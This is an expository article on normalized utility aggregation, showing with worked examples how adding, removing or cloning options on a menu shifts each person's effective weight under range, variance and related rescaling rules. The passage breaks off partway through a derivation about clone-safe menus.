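# How adding, removing or duplicating options changes the result of normalized utility aggregation

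## What is normalized aggregation, and where does the menu enter?

Normalized aggregation is a family of rules for combining several people's preferences into one group ranking. Each rule takes every person's utility function (a set of numbers representing how much the person prefers some options to others), rescales it so that its spread matches a common standard, and adds the results across people. The option with the highest total ranks first. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use these rules when preferences conflict and there is no direct way to tell whose are stronger.

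The stretching requires a list of options over which to measure the spread. Often that list is the menu, the set of options from which the group must choose. In that case, whoever draws up the menu also influences how much each person counts.

### Utilities without a common unit

These utility functions go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 studied preferences over lotteries, or gambles with known probabilities. Suppose a person can rank all lotteries consistently, does not treat any outcome as infinitely better or worse than another, and does not reverse a preference between two lotteries when both are mixed with the same third one. Then we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof of this theorem.

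A person's utilities are derived from her choices. Suppose someone prefers the beach to the museum and the museum to the office. She can have either the museum for certain or a gamble that leads to the beach with probability $p$ and otherwise to the office. If she is indifferent at $p = 0.7$, the museum's utility is seven tenths of the way from the office's to the beach's. Her choices determine only this relative position, so the utilities 0, 0.7 and 1 describe her preferences, and so do 20, 90 and 120. In general, if $u$ represents a person's preferences, so does $a + bu$ for any constant $a$ and any positive $b$. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, much as on a thermometer. *Game Theory* (2015), a textbook, shows that there is always a version of the function that assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best.

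The choice of zero and unit doesn't matter for one person, because every version of their utilities leads to the same choices. But the choice of unit can change the result when we add two people's utilities. Say Ann prefers option $x$ to option $y$ by 1 unit and Bob prefers $y$ to $x$ by 0.8. The sum favors $x$. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by ten, his preferences stay the same, but the sum now favors $y$. List (2002) states formally in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* that the ratio of one person's gain to another's changes when their utilities are rescaled separately, so a statement about that ratio has no meaning without some further assumption. We need to fix each person's unit but not their zero, because adding 100 to all of Bob's utilities raises every option's total by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

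John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if each person's preferences and the group's preferences all satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and the group never goes against a unanimous preference, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. His theorem does not determine the weights. Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that a planner could satisfy Harsanyi's conditions while almost ignoring a person with "bad taste", or while giving extra weight to someone whose preferences are unusual. Normalization is one way to set the weights.

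### The rescaling rules and the weights they imply

Call the set of options over which a rule measures each person's spread the reference set, $R$. Range normalization sets each person's worst option in $R$ to 0 and the best to 1:

$$\tilde u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \min_R u_i}{\max_R u_i - \min_R u_i}$$

Adding up utilities on this scale goes by the name of relative utilitarianism. Variance normalization divides by the standard deviation instead. With $\mu_i$ for person $i$'s average utility over the options in $R$,

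$$\tilde u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{y \in R}\bigl(u_i(y) - \mu_i\bigr)^2}$$

This formula counts every option once, but a rule could also count some options more heavily, for instance by how likely they are to come up.

Both formulas have the same shape: subtract something, then divide by a measure of spread, $s_i(R)$. The subtracted part is a constant for each person and drops out of every comparison between two options. What remains is

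$$\sum_i \tilde u_i(x) - \sum_i \tilde u_i(y) = \sum_i \frac{1}{s_i(R)}\,\bigl(u_i(x) - u_i(y)\bigr)$$

Every normalization rule is a weighted sum of the original utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, and person $i$'s effective weight is one divided by that person's measured spread. Dividing by the spread cancels the arbitrary unit of each person's utilities. If Bob multiplies his utilities by ten, his spread also grows tenfold, his weight falls to a tenth, and the group ranking does not change. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, writes relative utilitarianism in this form, as a sum of utilities each divided by its range. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has a range of zero, and Dhillon leaves that person out of the sum.

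There are other ways to normalize utilities besides range and standard deviation. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord collect the proposals and add some of their own in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The table applies them to three people and four options. The options are worth 0, 0, 10 and 10 to Ann; 0, 5, 5 and 10 to Bob; and 0, 10, 10 and 10 to Cam. The last three columns give each person's effective weight, with Ann's set to 1 in every row.

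| Rule | Spread that the rule makes equal | Ann | Bob | Cam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | best minus worst | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | standard deviation | 1 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| Max-mean | best minus average | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean-min | average minus worst | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Mean absolute difference | average gap between two options | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | average gap from the middle value | 1 | 2 | 2 |

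All three people have the same range, so range normalization gives them equal weight. Under the other rules, a person's weight also depends on where the middling options lie. Cam, who dislikes one option and is content with the rest, has twice Ann's weight under max-mean and two thirds of Ann's weight under mean-min.

### Why give everyone the same spread?

The usual reason for normalizing is fairness. In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, Aziz (2019) compares normalization in voting to giving each voter one vote, a single unit of utility to spread over the alternatives. Without normalization, the outcome favors whoever has the largest utilities. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord speak of a "principle of equal say", which they deliberately leave vague at first and then try to make precise.

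The meaning of equal say depends on how one interprets the rescaled numbers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish several readings. On the first, people's best and worst options really are equally good and equally bad for them, so the rescaled numbers are accurate. On the second, some people do feel more strongly than others, but it would be unfair to let a "utility monster" with enormous preferences dominate everyone else. On the third, there is no fact about how the strength of different people's preferences compares, but people still need some scale on which to reach an agreement. The first reading is hard to reconcile with measuring spread over the menu, since it is hard to believe that a new item on a list changes how strongly Ann feels about the old ones. The other two are easier to reconcile with it, but they require an explanation of why this particular list is the fair one.

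The 0-1 scale gives somebody with much to gain or lose from the decision the same spread as somebody who barely cares. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, accept that their approach treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who in 1938 called equal capacity for satisfaction an ethical principle and not something that science could demonstrate. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the 0-1 scale is the only way to compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied, that it is unfair, and that well-being therefore cannot consist in preference satisfaction. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the first claim fail. The table above also casts doubt on that claim, since it contains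 five other scales.

### The case for 0-1 scaling, and Sen's objection

Much of the theory concerns range normalization and starts from a remark by Kenneth Arrow. In 1951, Arrow proved that no reasonable rule can build a group ranking from individual rankings if the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. He observed that evidence that one person prefers $x$ to $y$ more strongly than another does would have to come from how both people compare $x$ and $y$ with other alternatives. Following this suggestion, *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) weakens Arrow's axioms, applies them to preferences over lotteries, and proves that exactly one rule satisfies them, which is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them.

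Börgers and Choo have since derived the same rule from simpler axioms. The relative weight of two people may depend only on those two people's preferences, and everyone's preferences must be treated symmetrically. The weights must also stay the same when people change their minds only about "redundant" options, those that each person finds exactly as good as some lottery over the remaining ones. The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many alternatives as people. Börgers and Choo also found errors in an earlier axiomatization that Dhillon published in 1998, and they do not know whether it can be repaired. Brandl's *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends the approach to people who disagree about probabilities as well as values. The group averages their beliefs and sums their utilities after rescaling them to the same range.

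Well before these theorems, Amartya Sen doubted in 1970 that 0-1 scaling is the right way to give people an equal say. Sen wrote that setting the worst option to 0 and the best to 1 looks fair, but that other systems have "comparable symmetry". For example, one could set the worst option to 0 and make the utilities of all the options add up to 1. With a fixed number of options, this is the mean-min rule in the table, which gives Cam a third less weight than Ann, while the 0-1 scale gives them equal weight.

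The axioms answer Sen only for someone who already finds them compelling. Börgers and Choo's system depends largely on its condition about redundant options. Moving a middling option up or down changes a standard deviation or an average but not the range, so anyone who thinks middling options should matter will reject the condition. Börgers and Choo offer the axioms as a description of how a planner might choose, and don't ask anyone to accept the condition on moral grounds. Karni and Weymark rely on a different axiom, which requires the group to be indifferent when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. But they already measure strength on the 0-1 scale, and they acknowledge that this is a normative judgment and that other measures are possible.

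Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord respond to Sen more directly, by arguing that some symmetric-looking rules are less even-handed than others. If two people's utilities are mirror images, so that one has a few terrible options and the other a few wonderful ones, max-mean favors the first person and mean-min the second, although neither seems to deserve more influence. That is a good reason to drop both rules. Range, variance and the two measures based on absolute differences all treat mirror images alike, so this argument does not decide between them. To compare them, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord try two precise definitions of equal say. Range normalization follows from reasonable assumptions under one definition and variance normalization under both, and they prefer variance "tentatively". Sen's objection therefore loses some of its force, but the scale is still partly a matter of choice.

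### The same mathematics for moral theories

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord were writing mainly about a different problem, which is how one person should choose when unsure which moral theory is true. One popular proposal is to choose the option with the highest expected "choice-worthiness", calculated by multiplying the option's value under each theory by one's credence in that theory and adding the results. This has the same problem as Ann and Bob's case, because each theory has its own unit of value. In 2000, the philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested that the best action available in a situation should count as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. This is range normalization with theories in place of people.

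The result can depend heavily on the set of options over which the range is taken, as a case from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues shows. Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony up to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. If the ranges cover everything the two theories could ever be used to assess, the lie takes up the whole of the absolutist scale, while a few lives take up a minute part of the utilitarian one. Sophie must then tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this incredible and count it against range normalization. If the ranges are instead measured over the two actions open to her at the door, as Lockhart proposed, each theory has a difference of exactly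 1 between lying and not lying, so the credences decide the matter by 99 to 1 and Sophie lies. Similarly, when people's utilities are aggregated over a menu of two options, range normalization is a majority vote, since everyone who is not indifferent contributes one full unit to one side.

### Menu and reference set

Lockhart's version is an example of narrow normalization, which measures spread within each decision's own menu, whereas broad normalization measures it across all the decisions or options that might arise. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, make the same distinction for groups of people. They derive two versions of relative utilitarianism that differ only in the set used to fix everyone's 0 and 1. In the notation above, the first version has $R = S$, where $S$ is the menu, and the second has $R = A$, where $A$ is the set of all possible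 alternatives. Each version violates a different one of Arrow's requirements.

The distinction matters because a person who controls the menu does not always control the reference set. When the two coincide, there are three basic things that such a person can do. They can add an option, remove one, or add a clone, which is an option that everyone values exactly as they value one already on the menu. (With an approximate clone, everyone's valuation is almost the same.)

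As Aziz notes, normalization prevents people from gaining by inflating all their utilities. Subtler misreports are still possible and have their own literature, but the menu effects described here don't depend on misreporting. From here on, we assume that everyone reports sincerely, so each $u_i$ stays fixed while the menu changes. The weights $1/s_i(R)$ can still change, and by different amounts for different people.

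## How does adding or removing one option change whose preferences count?

Suppose Ana and Ben must choose between three options, $x$, $y$ and $w$, and the group measures each person's spread using only the options on the menu. Ana values the options at 10, 4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 8 and 10. Each person's favorite is the other's worst option, and $y$ is a compromise that suits Ben better than Ana. Both have a range of 10, so range normalization gives them equal weight, and $y$ wins.

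Then somebody adds a fourth option, $z$, worth 5 to Ana and −30 to Ben.

| Option | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total without $z$ | Total with $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| $y$ | 4 | 8 | 1.2 | 1.35 |
| $w$ | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $z$ | 5 | −30 | | 0.5 |

The new option comes last, but $x$ now beats $y$, even though neither person has changed their mind about the original three. Ben's range has grown from 10 to 40, so his effective weight has fallen from 1/10 to 1/40, while Ana's is still 1/10. Ben prefers $y$ to $x$ by 8 units, which used to count for 0.8 and now counts for 0.2. Ana prefers $x$ to $y$ by 6 units, which counts for 0.6 in both cases. Adding an option that Ben finds disastrous has therefore changed the winner from $y$, which he could live with, to $x$, which he likes least of the original three.

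The ranking depends only on $r$, Ana's weight divided by Ben's, which equals Ben's spread divided by Ana's. $x$ beats $y$ if $6r > 8$, and $y$ beats $w$ if $4r > 2$. So among the original options, $w$ wins when $r$ is below 1/2, $y$ wins between 1/2 and 4/3, and $x$ wins above 4/3. Adding $z$ moves $r$ from 1 to 4, but any option that Ben values below about −3.3 would also have changed the winner from $y$ to $x$, provided that Ana's value for it was within her original range.

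Adding $z$ changes the winner in the same way under variance normalization. Over the original menu, Ana's standard deviation is about 4.1 and Ben's about 4.3. The totals are −0.09 for $x$, 0.30 for $y$ and −0.21 for $w$, so $y$ wins. With $z$ on the menu, Ben's standard deviation rises to 16.0 and Ana's falls slightly, to 3.6. The totals become 1.66 for $x$, 0.48 for $y$, −0.52 for $w$ and −1.61 for $z$, so $x$ wins. Adding $z$ raises $r$ from 1.05 to 4.5.

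### Range normalization and the ends of the scale

Under range normalization, an added option can leave a person's best and worst utilities alone or push one of them outward. It can therefore never raise anyone's weight, and it lowers the weight only of people whose range it extends. If it is worth $v$ to person $i$, whose utilities on the old menu $S$ ran from $a_i$ to $b_i$, the new weight is

$$\frac{1}{\max(b_i, v) - \min(a_i, v)}$$

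Everyone else gains influence in relative terms, although their own weights have not moved.

An option inside everybody's range does not affect how the others rank. Peitler and Schlag turn this property into an axiom. They call an option "comparable" to a set if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the set, where the lottery may differ from person to person. Their axiom requires that removing comparable options from the menu leave the ranking of the rest unchanged. They combine it with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a unanimity condition, equal treatment of people, and a ban on using preferences over anything off the menu. With $n$ people and at least $2n+4$ possible alternatives, range normalization over the menu is the only rule that satisfies all of these.

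So a group that accepts the other axioms and wants protection against moderate new options has to use the range, which leaves it exposed to extreme ones. This exposure does not shrink as the menu grows. Even on a menu of a thousand options, one new option a full range below Ben's previous worst halves his weight. But once $z$ is on the menu, adding a second option worth −20 to Ben does not change his weight any further.

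### Variance normalization and the options in between

With variance normalization, nearly every added option moves somebody's weight. Take a person whose utilities over $m$ options have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and add an option at distance $d$ from that mean. The mean shifts toward the newcomer by $d/(m+1)$. The old options' squared distances from the new mean add up to $ms^2 + m\,d^2/(m+1)^2$, and the new option contributes $m^2d^2/(m+1)^2$. Adding these and dividing by $m+1$ gives

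$$s_{\text{new}}^2 = \frac{m}{m+1}\,s^2 + \frac{m}{(m+1)^2}\,d^2$$

The first term is smaller than $s^2$ because the old variation is averaged over more options. The second is what the new option adds. The person's weight falls if $d^2 > s^2(m+1)/m$ and rises if $d^2$ is below that threshold. The option is then slightly more than one standard deviation from the mean at the threshold itself. For Ben, $d$ is 36 and the variance rises from 18.7 to 257. For Ana, $d$ is only a third of a unit, so her variance drops from 16.9 to 12.7 and her weight rises by 15%.

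That rise is close to the most that a single addition can give her. An option exactly at a person's mean multiplies their weight by $\sqrt{(m+1)/m}$, which comes to 15% for a menu of three and half a percent for a menu of a hundred. But if the option is equally bland for everyone, all the weights rise by the same factor and the ranking stays as it was. It helps to measure the distance in each person's own standard deviations, as $\delta_i = d_i/s_i$. The formula then becomes

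$$s_{i,\text{new}}^2 = \frac{m}{m+1}\,s_i^2\left(1 + \frac{\delta_i^2}{m+1}\right)$$

and everything outside the bracket, apart from the person's old variance, is common to all. Relative weight moves away from people for whom the new option is unusual and toward people for whom it is ordinary.

One argument for variance normalization helps explain why. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord imagine that every moral theory starts out indifferent between all options and has the same amount of credit to spend on moving away from indifference. The same picture works for people. If we measure credit as squared distance from indifference, $z$ alone takes up 71% of Ben's credit and about 0.1% of Ana's. Ben has little left for expressing a view about $x$, $y$ and $w$.

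Because middling options count under variance normalization, a manipulator can change the result without proposing anything extreme. For example, a manipulator could add two options to the original menu, worth 5 and 6 to Ana and both worth 0 to Ben. They lie inside both ranges, and nobody prefers either of them to $x$. Range normalization still selects $y$. Under variance normalization, Ana's standard deviation falls from 4.1 to 3.2 and Ben's rises from 4.3 to 4.5. This raises $r$ to 1.38, just past the threshold, so $x$ wins. Most of the change comes from Ana's weight, which rises by 27%, while Ben's falls by only 3%.

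On the three-option menu, variance normalization seems more fragile than range normalization. Adding an option worth 5 to Ana and −1 to Ben is enough to elect $x$ under variance normalization, while range normalization would need one worth less than −3.3 to Ben. Variance normalization is not always the more fragile rule, though, because a single outlier changes a standard deviation less when the menu is larger. To double someone's standard deviation, an added option must be about 4 standard deviations from their mean on a menu of three, and about 17.5 on a menu of a hundred.

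### What a successful insertion needs

Suppose $y$ is winning and a manipulator wants $x$. Let $G$ be the total by which $x$'s supporters prefer it to $y$ on the normalized scale, and $L$ the total by which everyone else prefers $y$. An added option that stretches each opponent's range by a factor $k$, and no supporter's range at all, lifts $x$ above $y$ when

$$k > \frac{L}{G}$$

For Ana and Ben this ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. It is a fair measure of how secure a winner is against this kind of interference. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives a case in which one theory values options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, another values them at 0, 90 and 100, and the decision-maker considers the two theories equally likely.

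When both theories are scaled to the same range, the compromise B wins easily. Here $L/G$ is 9, so an added option could displace B only if it stretched one theory's range more than nine times as much as the other's.

The manipulator also has to make sure that the added option does not win. With positive weights, an option cannot win if an existing option dominates it, meaning that the existing option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Both people prefer $x$ to $z$, so $z$ could not win. Ana doesn't have to value the added option either. If it had been worth 0 to her, the same as her existing worst option, it would have reduced Ben's weight just as much under range normalization.

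The manipulation can backfire if the added option extends the top of the opponent's scale rather than the bottom. Suppose the manipulator adds an option worth 40 to Ben and 5 to Ana. Ben's range again becomes 40 and his weight again falls to 1/40, but the new option gets a full point from Ben and half a point from Ana. Its total of 1.5 beats the 1.0 for $x$, so Ben's new favorite wins.

Adding an option can also shift the result too far. Suppose an ally of Ben's has added $v$, worth −15 to Ana and 5 to Ben. Ana's range is now 25, $r$ is 0.4, and $w$ wins. A mediator could restore the compromise $y$ by adding an option worth between about −23.3 and −2.5 to Ben. If the mediator adds $z$, worth −30 to him, $x$ wins instead. If each side adds an option that is very bad for the other, the result depends on which option is worse in proportion to the range it stretches.

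An option that is equally terrible for everyone has little effect. If $z$ is worth −30 to Ana as well, both ranges become 40. The totals are then 1.75, 1.80 and 1.75, so $y$ still wins, but by less, because all differences on the new scale are a quarter of their former size. Variance normalization gives the same winner. "Equally terrible" means here that the option stretches everyone's spread by the same factor, not that it is worse by the same number of units, since the units are arbitrary.

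Under the formulas, one person's weight can fall arbitrarily close to zero. If $z$ were worth −990 to Ben, his weight would be 1/1000, and Ana would in effect decide alone among the original options. In practice, the limit depends on how bad an option the manipulator can add. Larger groups offer some protection, because the option has to be extreme for enough people. Suppose there are a hundred people like Ana and a hundred like Ben, and $z$ is worth −30 to some of those like Ben and 0 to the others. Then $x$ overtakes $y$ only if $z$ is worth −30 to more than a third of the people like Ben. Even if $z$ were bad enough to reduce the weight of those who dislike it to almost nothing, they would have to make up more than a quarter of the people like Ben.

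Some options cannot win however the weights are shifted. For example, suppose a new option is worth 4.5 to both Ana and Ben. None of $x$, $y$ and $w$ dominates it, but a coin toss between $x$ and $w$ is worth 5 to each of them, so at least one of $x$ and $w$ has a higher total under any positive weights. A manipulator can at most bring about the options that come first under some set of positive weights, which in the original example means all three. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who may tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice, and shifting the weights is one way to do so.

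### Screening out the obvious insertions

A natural defense is to ignore dominated options when measuring spread. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes a similar approach, a measure called FLAW that sets each person's 0 and 1 using only the Pareto frontier, the options that no other option dominates. Since $x$ dominates $z$, adding $z$ would not change Ben's scale.

But the screen is easy to get around. If we replace $z$ with an option worth 10.5 to Ana and −30 to Ben, nothing dominates the new option, because it is Ana's favorite. Ben's range is still 40, Ana's has barely grown, and $x$ wins with 1.70 against 1.33 for $y$ and 1.0 for the new option. The manipulator now needs a proposal that somebody wants, which is harder to find than one nobody wants, though perhaps not by much.

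Bargaining has a stronger built-in screen. When Peitler and Schlag apply menu-based range normalization to bargaining, they count only options that every party likes at least as well as having no agreement. If having no agreement is worth 0 to both Ana and Ben, both versions of the disaster are excluded. An added option can then stretch Ben's range only by becoming his new favorite, so it gets a full point from him and at least ties with $x$. But this protection depends on what happens if talks fail and on each person having a veto, and in many group decisions nobody has one.

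### Removing an option

Under range normalization, removing an option, by contrast, can only raise weights, and only for people who had it as their sole best or sole worst. Removing $z$ from the four-option menu returns Ben's weight from 1/40 to 1/10 and changes the choice from $x$ back to $y$. If the menu had also contained an option worth −29 to Ben, removing $z$ would have shortened his range only from 40 to 39. Someone who wants to raise Ben's weight may therefore have to remove several similarly bad options, even though adding just one is enough to lower it.

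For variance normalization, let $m$ now be the number of options before the removal, $s$ the standard deviation over all of them, and $d$ the removed option's distance from their mean. Solving the earlier formula backward gives

$$s_{\text{new}}^2 = \frac{m}{m-1}\,s^2 - \frac{m}{(m-1)^2}\,d^2$$

The person's weight rises if $d^2 > s^2(m-1)/m$ and falls otherwise. Deleting an option lowers the weight of people who found it bland, relative to people who felt strongly about it.

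Arrow argued against 0-1 scaling with an example in which removing an option changes the winner, which Hillinger (2005) quotes in full in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*. Two people value $x$, $y$ and $z$ at 1, 0.9 and 0, and a third values them at 0.5, 1 and 0. The totals are 2.5 for $x$ and 2.8 for $y$, so $y$ wins. All three people put $z$ last, so Arrow thought that deleting it should make no difference. But deleting it shrinks the first two people's range from 1 to 0.1 and the third's from 1 to 0.5. Rescaling then multiplies the first two people's weight by ten and the third's by only two, and $x$ wins by 2 to 1. Although $z$ was everyone's worst option, it was not "equally terrible" in the sense of stretching everyone's range by the same factor.

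Hillinger replies that Arrow overlooked the possibility of measuring on an independent scale. In range voting, where each voter gives every candidate a score between fixed limits, a sincere voter's score for $y$ is the same whether or not $z$ is running. This defends range voting well if voters do have such a scale in mind. It doesn't defend normalization over the menu, because it requires the ends of the scale to mean something other than "best and worst of what is available". MacAskill and colleagues compare Lockhart's rule for moral theories to range voting, but the comparison holds only if voters rescale their scores for each list of candidates.

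### When a new option tells us something

Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects that Lockhart's rule makes the ranking of two actions depend on which other actions are available. But if strength of preference can be seen only by comparing them with further options, as Dhillon and Mertens hold, following Arrow, then a new option may provide evidence about what is at stake, and a change in the ranking may be an improvement.

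Peitler and Schlag retell an example by Pearce in which five children face a choice between $x$ and $y$. Under $x$, four of them get 1001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under $y$, the four get 1000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Range normalization over these two options gives $x$ four points and $y$ one. Suppose four more options are added, in each of which a different one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1001 toys. Each of these four children's scales now includes their own death, so losing one toy barely lowers their score. The total for $x$ is still 4, but $y$ now gets just under 5 and wins, as it surely should. In the original example, the extra options are conceivable but not feasible, and Peitler and Schlag use them to argue that preferences over options outside the menu should sometimes count. Putting these options on the menu would change the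 weights in the same way.

The arithmetic is the same as for Ana and Ben. An option that is terrible for someone makes that person's other preferences look small. Arguably, we even learn something true from $z$, because the gap between $x$ and $y$ is minor compared with how bad things could get for Ben. But the options are selected differently. Pearce's list contains a fatal option for every child, so all five scales reach down to the same kind of outcome. The menu with $z$ contains a disaster for Ben and none for Ana, though there are presumably outcomes that Ana would hate just as much. We learn how much worse Ben's life could be but nothing comparable about Ana's, and the rule gives Ben's preference between $x$ and $y$ less weight as a result. The information defense therefore works for a list drawn up evenly, but not for one drawn up to get a particular result.

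Uneven menus can also leave everyone worse off over time. Suppose Ana and Ben make their choice twice, with their utilities swapped the second time, and that utilities from the two decisions add up. If the compromise wins both times, each of them ends up with 12. Now add an option that is disastrous for Ben to the first menu and a matching one for Ana to the second. The group then picks Ana's favorite in the first decision and Ben's in the second, and each ends up with 10. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson finds the same kind of failure in decisions under moral uncertainty. Variance normalization and some other methods that avoid comparing theories directly can prescribe a series of choices that has lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person finds at all credible.

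## What happens when an option is duplicated?

Duplicating an option gives the group nothing new to choose, so it arguably should not affect the result. Voting theorists have worked out what this requires when voters rank the candidates. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, begins with an election for class treasurer. Tideman, aged 12, was running against a girl named Michelle and, after a quick calculation, nominated her best friend, Charlotte. Tideman got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If all of Charlotte's voters preferred Michelle to Tideman, Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte in the race.

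Tideman defines clones as a set of two or more candidates (but not the whole field) such that no voter ranks any other candidate between them or tied with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the set or whether a particular candidate outside it wins. The removal may change which clone wins.

Ordinary plurality voting fails this test, as the class election shows, because clones split their supporters' votes. The Borda rule fails because clones can help a candidate. It gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, so a candidate gains on the others when a clone is added that everyone ranks just below it. Instant-runoff voting passes because it repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice, so an eliminated clone's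 votes go to the remaining clones. Tideman also proposed a new rule, ranked pairs, which settles the head-to-head contests in order of their margins and skips any result that would contradict the earlier ones. Ranked pairs is independent of clones except in some cases with ties. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) adds a tie-breaking rule that fixes those cases.

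### Exact clones in added utilities

When a group adds utilities, a clone must be exactly as good as the original for everyone. Tideman briefly considers such "perfect clones" too, and notes that they do no harm in approval voting, where voters can approve as many candidates as they like. Anyone who approves one perfect clone can be expected to approve the others. Similarly, when utilities are added, a clone of Michelle would get the same total as Michelle and take nothing away from her. So a clone can affect the result only by changing people's weights.

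Under range normalization it cannot do that either. Suppose $a'$ is a clone of $a$, an option in the reference set $R$. Since $u_i(a') = u_i(a)$ for every person $i$,

$$\max_{R \cup \{a'\}} u_i = \max_R u_i \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{R \cup \{a'\}} u_i = \min_R u_i$$

Everyone's range and all the weights therefore stay the same. The old options keep their totals, and the clone ties with $a$.

The other normalization rules use averages over the options, and an option that appears twice counts twice in an average. Suppose 100 people value only $a$, 95 people value only $b$, and a third option $c$ is worthless to everyone. We can set the utility of a valued option to 1 and of any other to 0. With three options on the menu, everyone likes exactly one of them, so all 195 people have the same standard deviation, 0.471. Dividing by it gives $a$ a total of 212 and $b$ a total of 202, and $a$ wins.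 (These totals leave out the subtracted average.)

Now somebody adds a clone of $a$. The people who like $a$ now like two options out of four, so their standard deviation rises to 0.5. The people who like $b$ like one out of four, so their standard deviation falls to 0.433. The weights become 2 and 2.31, and $b$ wins by 219 to 200, even though the people who like $a$ still support it fully and are still the majority.

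The table shows the same calculation for all six rules. The second column gives the measured spread for a person who likes a share $p$ of the menu. Before cloning, $p$ is 1/3 for everybody, so $a$ wins under every rule.

| Rule | Spread | Total for $a$ after cloning $a$ | Total for $b$ after cloning $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | $1$ | 100 | 95 |
| Variance | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 200 | 219 |
| Max-mean | $1-p$ | 200 | 127 |
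| Mean-min | $p$ | 200 | 380 |
| Mean absolute difference | $2p(1-p)$ | 200 | 253 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | $\min(p, 1-p)$ | 200 | 380 |

Only range normalization keeps the original ratio of 100 to 95. Max-mean still elects $a$, but cloning $a$ greatly increases its lead, which gives people a reason to clone their own favorite. If the supporters of $b$ clone $b$ instead, $b$ wins by 190 to 133. Under the other four rules, cloning $a$ helps the people who oppose it.

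### Why copying an option can hurt it

The variance entry in the table comes from a short calculation. Someone who values a share $p$ of the menu at 1 and the rest at 0 has an average utility of $p$. The liked options are at a distance $1-p$ from this average and the others at a distance $p$, so the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

and the person's weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The weight is lowest, at 2, for someone who likes exactly half the menu. It rises to 3.3 for someone who likes a tenth of it or nine tenths of it. Cloning a person's favorite moves $p$ up. If that person liked only a few options to begin with, the clone brings $p$ closer to one half and lowers their weight.

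With two camps like those in the example, we can say exactly when this happens. Suppose the menu contains $j$ copies of $a$, $k$ copies of $b$ and $l$ options that both camps find worthless. Then the weight of a $b$ supporter divided by that of an $a$ supporter is

$$\sqrt{\frac{j\,(k+l)}{k\,(j+l)}}$$

If there are no worthless options ($l = 0$), the ratio is always 1 and clones have no effect, because one camp likes a share $p$ of the menu and the other a share $1-p$, which gives both the same standard deviation. But if there is even one worthless option, the camp whose favorite has more copies gets less weight per person, so each camp has a reason to copy the other's favorite. If $b$'s supporters add a copy of $a$, $a$'s supporters can restore the balance by adding a copy of $b$.

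Adding one copy of $a$ to the original menu, where $k$ and $l$ are both 1, raises the relative weight of $b$'s supporters by 15%, so 87 of them could outvote 100 supporters of $a$. Further copies of $a$ push this relative weight toward $\sqrt{2}$, so 71 could outvote 100 if they added enough copies. Copying $c$ as well removes this limit. With 200 copies each of $a$ and $c$ and one of $b$, ten supporters of $b$ could outvote a hundred supporters of $a$.

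Duplicating an option can have a large effect even when the menu is large. If the menu contains $a$, $b$ and 98 worthless options, one clone of $a$ raises the relative weight of $b$'s supporters by 41%. Because $a$'s supporters like only one option in a hundred, their utility for it is far from their average, so a copy of it considerably increases their standard deviation.

Some menus, however, are safe from cloning even under variance normalization. Let $q_x$ be the share of the menu taken up by option $x$ and its copies. A person's variance is then a sum over all pairs of distinct options:

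$$s_i^2 = \sum_{\{x,y\}} q_x q_y \bigl(u_i(x) - u_i(y)\bigr)^2$$

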